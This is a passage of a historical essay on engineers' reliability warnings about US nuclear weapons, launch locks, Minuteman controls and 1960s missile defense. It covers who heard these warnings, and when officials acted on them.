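# Technical warnings about the reliability of defense systems: when they changed decisions and when they failed, from the Cold War to military AI

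## What a reliability warning is and who decides

During the Cold War, engineers and scientists who worked on American weapons, warning computers and missile defenses repeatedly told officials that these systems could fail, with varying results. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, signed a letter arguing that seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon needed safety repairs or retirement. Officials responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified records. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney did not permanently bar the last disputed weapon from bombers on peacetime alert until 1990. The computer scientist David Parnas got attention much faster when he resigned from a Pentagon missile defense panel on June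 28, 1985, because he thought nobody could ever trust the software. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his resignation in the New York Times two weeks later, but the missile defense program continued for another eight years.

A reliability warning is a technical expert's claim, made to people who can act on it, that a system may fail in a way they have not allowed for. Fowler and Parnas each gave one. An engineer who confides doubts to a colleague has not given a warning, because the colleague cannot act on them. An analyst who tells a general that one missile in five will misfire has not given one either if the general already assigns two missiles to every target.

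### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its makers intend, when its users ask for it, under stated conditions. A radio that works in 99 of 100 workshop trials is 99 percent reliable in a workshop, but those trials don't show how reliable it is on a ship in a storm. Nuclear weapon safety is the assurance that a nuclear weapon does not detonate by accident. Sandia engineers use "always" for reliability and "never" for safety, as Brewer (2018) explains in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*. The weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits his colleague Peter Feaver with calling this a dilemma. Sagan thinks that political leaders asked the military commands for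 the impossible.

The first atomic bombs posed little conflict between safety and readiness. Donnell (2011) recounts in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that crews assembled them on the Pacific island of Tinian just before use, and that they could not explode until then. After assembly, a green plug shorted the electrical circuits, and before release a crew member replaced it with a red plug that completed them. The sealed-pit weapons of the late 1950s, by contrast, carry their fissile core permanently inside the high explosive, so they need less maintenance and can stand ready at short notice. But they can also explode at any time, and only switches and other hardware prevent an accident from causing a detonation.

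Every barrier an engineer adds to such a weapon is one more thing that has to open on command. For a long time the Navy wanted its shipboard weapons to have a removable part that the local commander would hold until the decision to fire. William Stevens, a Sandia safety manager who later wrote an internal history of the work, judged the same arrangement "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it reduced readiness too much.

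Safety and reliability requirements differ in what weapon designers call an abnormal environment, meaning an accident condition such as fire, crash, crushing or lightning. Donnell defines it as one in which people expect the weapon to stay safe but not fully reliable. A bomb that a fire ruins without setting off a nuclear detonation has met the safety requirement, even though it no longer works. The government limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, before the weapon has received its arming signals, and to one in a million per accident in an abnormal environment.

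### Where a warning can enter

No single official decides what the United States builds and deploys. The armed service that wants a weapon states what it should do, runs the program and then operates the weapon. Warnings about conventional weapons usually reach the service's program office first, and that office has a schedule to keep. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a major program typically starts buying in quantity only after a formal approval known as Milestone C. After that, acting on a warning can mean paying to modify hundreds of finished weapons rather than changing a drawing or a prototype.

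The Secretary of Defense and the Secretary's staff can overrule a service. Around 1970, a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the shielding around the launch circuits and launch the missile without authorization. The Navy proposed a fix. Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for nuclear weapons, thought it was too weak. He had no authority over the Navy, but Carl Walske, the Secretary's assistant for atomic energy, agreed with him, and the Navy had to change hardware and procedures across the fleet at a cost of millions of dollars. Walske acted as a sponsor, meaning an official or legislator with power over the decision who takes up someone else's warning.

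This route may be narrowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) noted that proposed legislation could pass authority down to individual programs and reduce oversight by the Secretary's office and the Joint Staff. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes that make speed a key measure of performance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reported that legislators added a caution about "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems". If decisions move down to the programs, an engineer who cannot persuade the program office will have fewer people above it to try.

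Nuclear weapons have two owners. The weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, belong to the Department of Energy, which inherited them from the Atomic Energy Commission. They design the weapons and know best how these might fail. The military sets the requirements and holds most of the finished product, so a laboratory that finds a fault in a deployed bomb can recommend a repair but cannot order one. The two departments settle such matters in the Nuclear Weapons Council. It replaced a committee made up only of Defense Department representatives, which by the 1980s, according to the Department of Defense, no longer had the staff or standing to weigh costs and set priorities. The Council decides how many weapons of each kind the country needs and reviews their refurbishment, as GAO, the audit body of Congress, described in 2015. (GAO was the General Accounting Office until 2004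 and is now the Government Accountability Office.)

Congress has since given the laboratories a protected route to the President. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 602*, the head of each laboratory assesses the weapons it is responsible for every year, and a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories must challenge the assessment. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy may attach comments to the resulting report but must pass it to the President unchanged. The President then forwards it to Congress, and if that doesn't happen, the laboratory heads brief the committees themselves. Nobody may punish or constrain a director for giving a professional view to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. The original version of this law dates to November 1997, more than two decades after Fowler's letter, and Congress justified it with a finding that the President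 needs honest opinions, "including dissenting views" (U.S. Code, 2011).

The protection covers directors and members of the Council but not the engineers who work for them, a limit that matters for nearly every episode in this history. Fowler, as a vice president, would not have been covered. The annual reports are also classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they include concerns raised by lower-level staff.

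A President can quickly settle disputes that the departments have argued over for years, and gets technical advice through a few people: the science adviser, the national security adviser and their staffs. An expert who knows one of them can skip several layers of the bureaucracy. Congress is slower and more open. It controls spending in detail. For fiscal year 2026, it gave the Navy more regular funding for destroyers and a submarine than the Navy had requested (Gettinger, 2026). It can also give critics a public platform. In December 1985, Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could never trust the missile defense software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). GAO's auditors can request a program's test data on behalf of legislators who would not know which data to ask for.

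### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Any of these officials may reasonably ask for proof. The natural proof is a test, and for rare failures tests run into simple arithmetic.

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials do not affect one another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers run *n* trials and see no failure. To find how large *p* could still be, they look for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

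(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*, because with any higher probability a run without failures would have been less likely than 1 in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to the statistician James Hanley and recommends it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disaster with a new procedure.

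To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100 trials, engineers need 299 trials without a failure, which many test programs can run. To show that it fails no more than once in a million, they need about 3 million, which would take some 340 years at one trial an hour, day and night. Shorter runs without a failure are weak evidence, because a system that fails on average once in 100 trials will still pass 100 in a row more than a third of the time.

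Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents that detonated or burned a weapon's high explosive or spread radioactive contamination. None produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If these accidents were independent, comparable trials, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation at about 9 percent per accident, which is 90,000 times the government's limit.

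Even 9 percent is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials resemble use. The 32 accidents involved weapons of different designs in different kinds of fire and fall, and the next accident might crush, burn and electrify a weapon in an order that no earlier one had. When trials and use differ, more trials do not help, because the bound holds only for the conditions tested. Parnas made this kind of objection to missile defense when he argued that nobody could ever test the computers under anything like a real attack.

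High reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically in software too. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the failure rates that life-critical programs require. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore, writing from a British defense laboratory, partly disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case and thinks that engineers who skip it may miss chances to reduce risk, though he does not expect it to be practical every time.

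Warnings based on the figure 3/*n* can overstate the risk, because it is an upper limit that people often mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on medical risk, points to a problem with combining such limits. Suppose a machine has ten essential parts, each with 300 clean trials. Adding up ten limits of 1 percent gives a 10 percent chance of failure for the machine, but the ten clean runs taken together support a limit of about 1 percent. An engineer who argued from the larger number would be raising a false alarm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends starting from everything already known about the system, then adjusting for the trial results.

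Weapon engineers had reached a similar position by different reasoning. Donnell calls it impossible to "test-in" safety. Destructive tests cost too much, the facilities for many of them do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident. Designers rely instead on known physics. For example, they might choose a vital part that is certain to melt, disabling the weapon, before heat can break down the barrier that keeps electricity out.

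Many warnings have to rest on reasoning about how a system could fail. An engineer can point to a path that current could take through charred insulation, or to an input that the programmers never considered, but has no failed weapon or lost battle to show as evidence. The official hearing the warning can point to a clean record. Much then depends on who has to prove what. Donnell argues that designers must "prove the design is safe" and that reviewers need only challenge them. An official who asks the person giving the warning to prove the design dangerous reverses that burden, often without noticing.

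### Judging influence

A warning has influence when a design, deployment, budget or procedure changes at least partly because of it, according to records or participants. Making headlines or being correct does not count as influence.

Officials *adopt* a warning when they make the change before the failure it describes. If they make the change only after something has gone wrong, they *adopt it after an accident*, and the warning's influence is harder to judge because the accident alone might have been enough to prompt the change. They *adopt it in form only* when they order a study, write a rule or create an office but leave the system unchanged. They *reject* it when they decline to act, whether or not they punish the person who gave it.

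Cases can move between these outcomes. For weapons already in service, Fowler's letter at first led to little more than studies, and the last of the dangerous ones stayed on alert until 1990. A warning is also often only part of the reason a weapon is retired, because weapons leave service when they grow old, when a treaty covers them or when the money runs out. The phrase "at least partly" is deliberately broad, since a stricter test would leave almost no cases to compare.

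### The limits of the record

Much of the evidence is secret, and some of it came out slowly. Stevens finished his history in 2001 and wanted it to circulate widely among government weapons specialists, but Sandia restricted it more tightly. He wrote a shorter version, and the Department of Energy raised the classification of that one too. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, with much of the passage on a 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina still blacked out.

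The people who gave the warnings also wrote many of the accounts. Stevens worked as a project engineer on an early missile warhead before he turned to safety, according to his text at the National Security Archive. He calls his own style "personal, informal and candid" and names the officials he fought. The Archive's editors value his history but note that a complete one would need the views of the military commands, the Secretary of Defense's office and the energy agencies. The Archive called *Always/Never*, Sandia's documentary film on nuclear weapon safety, both a sophisticated public relations effort and a serious history that gives time to internal critics such as the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy.

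Warnings that proved wrong are mostly missing from the record. After an accident, investigators search the files and usually find a memo that predicted it. Nobody searches the files of the systems that worked, where there may be just as many memos. The surviving cases can therefore show how officials treated warnings that later looked sound, but not what share of all warnings deserved action. An official in 1974 could not tell whether a warning was sound from who had sent it. The absence of a disaster does not show whether a warning was sound either. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation are consistent with a safe weapon, but also, at 95 percent confidence, with one that has a one-in-eleven chance of detonating in each accident.

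## Locks and launch switches for nuclear weapons, 1958–1962

American nuclear weapons had no coded locks in the 1950s, and until 1957 a single airman might have access to a weapon. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, studied the danger at RAND, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force. In October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves. Iklé relied on reasoning because no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident or without orders.

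### Iklé's argument

The risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation grows with the number of weapons, even if each weapon stays equally safe. If each weapon has a chance *p* of detonating this way in a given year, the chance of at least one such detonation among *N* weapons is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small. With an illustrative *p* of one in a million, the roughly 300 atomic bombs the United States had when the Korean War began would carry a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,300. For 10,000 weapons, the risk would be about 1 in 100 each year and almost 10 percent over a decade.

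Handling raises *p* as well. Crews move, load and service a bomb on an alert aircraft, and they can make a mistake at each step, whereas a bomb in a depot faces few such risks. A long safe record from years when the military had few weapons and mostly kept them in storage is therefore weak evidence that thousands of weapons standing ready will be safe.

Safety devices against accidents work because accidents are not deliberate, but a mentally ill technician can act deliberately and knows the steps a legitimate user would take. In any force of many thousands, some people will have a mental breakdown each year, and no screening catches all of them.

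A single detonation could do political damage well beyond the blast, for instance if allied governments then refused to host American weapons. A second RAND study, *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage*, also considered the possibility that an enemy might explode a weapon and make it look like an American accident.

Iklé wanted two people in charge of critical controls at all times, coded locks, and wider use of environmental sensors. These sensors keep the arming circuit open until they detect the physical conditions of real use, such as a missile's acceleration. They protect against a fire or a fall but do not stop someone who launches the missile, which is why Iklé also wanted the locks.

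RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon, where General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, heard about the study. According to Iklé (2005), in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, LeMay ordered a flurry of actions that carried out every recommendation. Iklé was recalling events from almost half a century earlier, and his account overstates what LeMay did about the locks, which the Air Force and the other services opposed. The account fits the two-person rule much better, since that rule needed no new hardware and left the Air Force in control of the weapons.

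Iklé shares credit for the sensors with the weapons laboratories, which had already begun to make the changes he was urging. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) dates the sensors' arrival in warheads to 1958 and the three laboratories' first joint safety manifesto to 1957–1959. (S2C is Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and control.)

### A lock for the NATO weapons

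The locks gained support because of a different worry, that the United States might not control the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO allies. By 1960 allied pilots and missile crews were to deliver these weapons in a war, although American law required American custody. Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, toured the European bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. Agnew later recalled seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a lone American sentry who had no good way to stop the pilots from taking off.

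Agnew realized that a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon could prevent someone who had the weapon from using it. He took an early version, built with Sandia, to a closed hearing of the committee in Washington. Two American custodians would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable and turn knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each custodian knew only two of the digits. The right code would make small gears and cams inside the weapon turn and close a break in the arming circuit, which took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes. Without the code, nothing done at the aircraft's controls could close the circuit. The committee members agreed that the country needed the device.

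A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorization. Sandia first called it a "prescribed action link" but switched to the less restrictive-sounding name in the hope of winning over the military. A PAL does not make unauthorized use impossible. According to Blair's *Mad Fiction* (2014), it gives the owner time to react, and analysts rate each type by how long someone would need to get around it.

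The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Joint Chiefs of Staff all opposed putting locks on nuclear weapons, as did the commanders of NATO and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. They argued that opening a lock takes time, and that troops in Europe might have only minutes to use their weapons. A lock could also fail, or the headquarters holding the code could be destroyed before sending it. They also considered locks unnecessary because the weapons in Europe were already "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them". The Joint Chiefs concluded: "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness."

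That sentence is probably true, and the objection about lost communications was serious. But the third part of the case assumed what was in dispute, because the Joint Committee was alarmed by the operational requirements themselves, which put allied crews on quick alert with live weapons.

President Kennedy read the committee's report after he took office in 1961, stopped further dispersal of weapons to the allies and ordered studies. Sandia began a crash program. *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) reports that an official who visited the laboratories found two efforts, one at Livermore and one at Sandia. The Sandia effort had produced a simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, and the engineers expected to have the lock ready that fall.

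Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, now became the sponsor of the locks. In a memorandum of May 29, 1962, he distinguished four purposes a lock might serve: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought existing measures had already at least partly met the first aim, which was Iklé's. The last could not be achieved until engineers could build weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with.

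Wiesner answered each of the military's objections. He wrote that the hardware was so simple that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. Any level of command could hold the code, and a system that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit a number. In an emergency, headquarters could give the number to the American custodian on the spot, which would restore the same readiness as without locks. This last point shifted the dispute from the hardware to the procedure for releasing the code, which a President could change by telephone.

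The memorandum offered five programs. The smallest covered Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million. The largest would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. It covered every weapon dispersed to NATO, including those for American forces, bases in Britain and Navy aircraft on carriers in European waters. Bombs that could not easily take the electromechanical lock would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that soldiers might fire from the front line.

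Kennedy chose the largest option. On June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), released as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he committed the government to putting locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks.

Officials acted on this warning before the failure it described had happened, despite united military opposition. The cost was low, working hardware existed, and the people who had raised the alarm could show it to legislators in a hearing room. Iklé's influence on the decision is harder to determine. He had proposed coded locks two years before Agnew's tour, but the Joint Committee acted more out of concern about custody of weapons in allied hands than about madness or accident. The order covered only NATO weapons, not the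 bombers and missiles that SAC kept in the United States, where a second dispute was already under way.

### Fifty missiles at once

The Minuteman was the Air Force's new solid-fuel missile, which could be fired from an underground silo within a minute or two. A squadron of 50 missiles had five launch control centers, each with a crew of two. A launch required commands from two of the five centers and fired all 50 missiles, with no way to launch fewer.

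Launch commands traveled as coded electrical signals through buried cables. At each silo, an electromechanical decoder turned a wheel as it received them, and the wheel's position determined whether the missile fired. John Rubel, a senior civilian in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, objected that the President could not launch fewer than 50 missiles at a time, and that stray electrical pulses might imitate a launch command and fire a squadron by accident.

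Air Force files document the challenge from November 2, 1960, when Rubel signed a memorandum on Minuteman. In December it went to General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development, as a list of Minuteman characteristics "of concern to DOD" (the Department of Defense). Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Air Force about Minuteman's "flexibility" in April 1961. By July 14 his subject line was "Flexibility and Safety", and within two weeks the Air Force had drawn up terms of reference for an outside review. Fowler would have to make such a challenge from much further away in 1974, but Rubel worked on the Secretary's own staff and raised the matter before the first missile was in its silo.

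James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later headed NASA, chaired the review. Its members came from Bell Laboratories, RAND, Harvard, Caltech, the CIA and the Pentagon, and they reported on September 27 in the US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961). On the electrical problem, the engineers calculated the odds that a random series of digits would produce a valid code. They also recommended that a decoder lock itself for at least a minute after receiving a wrong code, so that finding the right one by chance or sabotage would take far longer. They advised against putting any missile on alert without some monitor on the position of the wheel.

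The program's specifications already set extremely small probabilities for a false launch over ten years. The committee thought the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst way to fail was probably much higher than the quoted figure, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts missed a dangerous flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance that such a flaw would cause a launch within ten years. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, and more careful calculations about the known flaws cannot lower it below that.

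The committee also doubted the practice of multiplying probabilities to get such figures, because it assumes that events are independent. People in similar surroundings may not act independently, and the members noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts.

Some of the flaws they found had nothing to do with noise:

- During maintenance, one person could reach the decoders in the silos, learn the launch codes and, with enough time, generate two commands and fire the squadron.
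- If one crew sent a launch order and another canceled it, the system stayed primed, and a single further order from a different center would set it off. Crews would then be "quite trigger happy", the committee wrote.
- Intruders could get into a silo faster than guards could respond.

The main remedy was a launch enable system, which would keep every missile disabled until an order to enable it arrived over a separate communications network. A false signal on the launch cables could not launch a disabled missile. The committee's first idea was to station someone beside each silo to throw a switch. Air Force program officials objected that staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the missile's operating cost over five years, and that the men would need shelter against attack. They also argued that people would relax other precautions if they trusted the man at the switch. The committee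 accepted the first two objections and dismissed the third as a matter of training. It settled for a switch in the launch control center that worked a motor in the silo, and it listed the weaknesses of that compromise, including the switch's location in the same room as the launch controls.

The schedule shaped the design as much as money did. SAC expected its first missile in July 1962, and the first four wings, of 150 missiles each, were to follow at short intervals. A major change could take two years to pass through testing. The enable system was chosen partly because the Air Force could build its main features into the first wing. The committee believed that the Air Force could have made all of these changes two or three years earlier if it had invited the President's science advisers and the Secretary's staff to the first design reviews, but it had instead asked SAC, which cared most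 about getting missiles off the ground.

SAC complained in December 1961 and January 1962 about how the changes would affect its schedule. By then, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric had written to the Air Force about Minuteman's safety. Crews got an enable switch and the ability to fire selected missiles. Rubel's warning has a strong claim to influence by the standard used here, because documents connect his memorandum to the Secretary with the review and the hardware.

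The redesign left some of the danger in place. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that it kept the timer that lets one crew's command eventually take effect, although many believe the timer was abolished. In his account, a single crew can still launch the whole squadron after at least half an hour if enemy attack has destroyed the other four crews or none of them cancels the order. The crews' 1962 manual described an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch already existed and that "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. Resetting the missile would hold it for about two hours and forty minutes. Meanwhile, the Air Force was presenting Minuteman's safety as perfect.

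### The zero codes

Bruce Blair served from 1972 to 1974 as a launch control officer with ten missiles and backup responsibility for 40 more, according to the National Park Service. The enabling panel in his bunker had eight thumbwheels on which crews were supposed to dial a number. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair wrote that SAC had quietly set the number to 00000000, and that the launch checklist told crews to check that every wheel was still at zero. Former Defense Secretary McNamara, who believed he had personally seen to the installation of locks on Minuteman, said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

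The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the Pentagon whether the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros. The Air Force replied that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 edition lists 00000000 as the normal thumbwheel setting, and its launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition lists a different normal setting and adds a step in which the crew enters an unlock code. SAC had replaced the panels in 1977. According to its official history for that year, the new equipment was meant to remove the launch enable code from the control center and end the center's "independent launch capability".

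The Air Force may have a narrow defense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the enabling command. The zeros may therefore have been the resting position of the dials, while the missiles received a different code stored in the equipment. Blair disputes this and says the missiles would not accept a launch command without the eight zeros. The disagreement matters little for safety because, as SAC's history concedes, the crew had everything it needed in the room on either account.

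SAC's use of the zeros does not seem to have defied Kennedy's order of 1962, although popular versions such as Commonplace Facts (2020) link the two. The order, NSAM 160, covered weapons in NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on whether to fit PALs to Minuteman, according to the catalog entry for the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The panel also unlocked the missile rather than the warhead, so it was not a PAL in the strict sense. But SAC did nullify a safeguard that McNamara thought he had.

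The enable switch protected against Rubel's stray pulses whatever number was on the dials, because the missile stayed disabled even if electrical noise reached it through the launch cables. But until 1977 the code gave no protection against a crew that decided to launch on its own. The only safeguard was the rule that two people must act together. The Fletcher committee had thought two people too few for 50 missiles, and Blair writes that crews routinely broke the rule by sleeping on duty.

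After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair wrote to it, and then worked through members of Congress, to warn that terrorists might seize a launch center and that working codes would stop them. He published this argument with a co-author in 1977. His 2004 column mentions the publication and says in the next sentence that SAC activated the locks that year. SAC's history gives another reason. The command wanted fewer missile crews to save money, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. With only one person awake, it needed a code that the crew did not have.

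## Missile defense and its computers, 1958–1976

The locks and launch switches of 1962 were meant to keep American weapons from firing when nobody wanted them to, but a missile defense had to fire at the right moment, on its first real use, perhaps after years of standing idle. From the late 1950s, physicists who advised the White House warned that the proposed designs could not do this, and Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to deploy a missile defense. When President Johnson's administration approved a system in 1967, some of the same physicists took their warning to Congress and the press. Computer specialists joined them in 1969 with an argument about software that officials found much easier to ignore.

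### What the system had to do

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and for most of that time the curve of the Earth would have hidden it from American ground radars. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would have had perhaps ten minutes to detect and track the incoming objects, predict where each would land, decide which were warheads, and launch nuclear-armed interceptors and guide them close enough to destroy the warheads. Computers had to do nearly all of this, since no crew could follow hundreds of tracks at that speed.

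The physicists' main objection was the difficulty of telling warheads from decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light object down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a cloud of foil strips called chaff can hide both from radar. Air resistance slows the balloon more than the warhead, but the difference shows only below an altitude of roughly 100 kilometers. From there, a warhead traveling at 7 kilometers a second, at about 23 degrees to the ground, lands in some 35 seconds. If the defender waits until the decoys can be identified, interceptors must launch and hit within that time, so they can protect only the area near them. Firing earlier means shooting at everything, including balloons that cost far less than the interceptors.

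Nuclear explosions can also blind radar. A burst high in the atmosphere knocks electrons loose from the air, and these absorb and bend radar waves until they recombine. An attacker could set off the first warhead for this purpose, and the defender's own interceptors would have a similar effect. A physicist could estimate these effects from known laws and a few measured quantities, without seeing the defender's computer programs.

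### Two presidents and Nike-Zeus

Each radar in Nike-Zeus, the Army's first ABM system, could follow only one target at a time, so a modest number of warheads and decoys arriving together would overwhelm a battery. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower set up a President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members advised against producing Zeus, as did the physicist Herbert York, who ran the Pentagon's research. Eisenhower kept Zeus in development, and his administration declined to spend production money that Congress had approved.

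In 1961 the Army asked Kennedy to approve production of Zeus. Wiesner, who had served on Eisenhower's committee, was now in the White House, and Kennedy again withheld production. In July 1962 a Zeus fired from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific passed close enough to an Atlas missile's warhead that, by the Army's estimate, the interceptor's nuclear charge would have destroyed it. But the Army had arranged the test itself and used a single target, while the advisers' objection concerned many objects arriving at once. In January 1963 Defense Secretary McNamara replaced Zeus with a new development program, Nike-X. Its radars steered their beams electronically and could follow many objects, and its short-range interceptor, Sprint, was fast enough to be launched after the atmosphere had stripped away the decoys.

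The warning therefore changed both the decision and the design before any failure occurred, even though one of the armed services wanted to build the system. York did not think the redesign settled the matter. He told Congress in 1963 that offensive missiles would always have the advantage over defensive ones (Webber, 2014, *The problem of missile defence*).

The advisers who persuaded two presidents against Nike-Zeus on physical grounds gave its computing much less scrutiny and judged it sound. The *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Arguments That Count* says Wiesner's committee wholeheartedly approved the system, but the words it quotes approve the design only "from a data processing point of view".

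### From Sentinel to the tied vote

In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin national defense against a small Chinese missile attack, in a speech that mostly explained why a defense against the Soviet Union would be futile. The following March Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and longtime Pentagon adviser, explained the decoy and blackout arguments to general readers in a Scientific American article. They argued that even China could afford such countermeasures. Supporters of missile defense disputed this claim. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey objected to the sophisticated technology that the article credited to China. Their letter was printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of correspondence on the ABM debate.

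The Army planned to put some of the nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and people in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested. *Insiders and outsiders*, by the historian Benjamin Wilson (2014), describes arms control experts who rallied alongside these residents and criticized the system in congressional testimony while still using their connections to the White House.

On March 14, 1969, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same technology at 12 sites, mainly to protect Minuteman missiles in their silos. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had discussed Safeguard with the President's science advisers before the decision. Garwin, one of those advisers, wrote that Foster brought it to them on March 17, three days after the announcement. The physicist Sidney Drell served on the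 O'Neill committee, a panel of outside experts that reviewed Safeguard for the Pentagon. He said that Foster's remarks attributed recommendations to the panel that it had never made, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a study that accuses officials of publicly misrepresenting confidential advice on Sentinel and Safeguard.

Advisers who could no longer count on being heard in private testified in public. York told senators that an ABM system needed a hair trigger to meet a surprise attack and a stiff trigger so that it would never fire by accident. This was the always/never dilemma again, with only minutes to resolve it. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) printed his testimony in its newsletter, and IEEE Spectrum (1969), an electrical engineers' magazine, published arguments against the system by the MIT political scientist George Rathjens and for it by the strategist Donald Brennan.

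Garwin later argued that Safeguard was worth buying only if the number of Soviet SS-9s, the heavy missiles that most worried the Pentagon, fell within a certain range. Below that range, enough Minutemen would survive without any defense, and above it, the SS-9s would overwhelm Safeguard. He thought the range might be as narrow as 10 percent. The Soviet Union could also aim other missiles at the two radars on which the defense of any Minuteman depended. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the threat grew, so Garwin was judging a fixed defense against an offense that was free to change.

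On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat it, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, failed 51 to 49 the same day.

### The computer professionals of 1969

A month before the vote, Computers and Automation (1969), a trade magazine, printed a letter from Daniel McCracken, a writer of programming textbooks. He argued that the ABM would escalate the arms race, divert money from better uses and rely on computers that could not do the job. He asked readers to sign a statement calling it "both bad national policy and bad computing". Computer Professionals Against the ABM grew out of this campaign. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, also opposed the system. J. C. R. Licklider, who had directed computing research for the Pentagon,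 wrote the chapter on software in a book against Safeguard that Wiesner helped edit.

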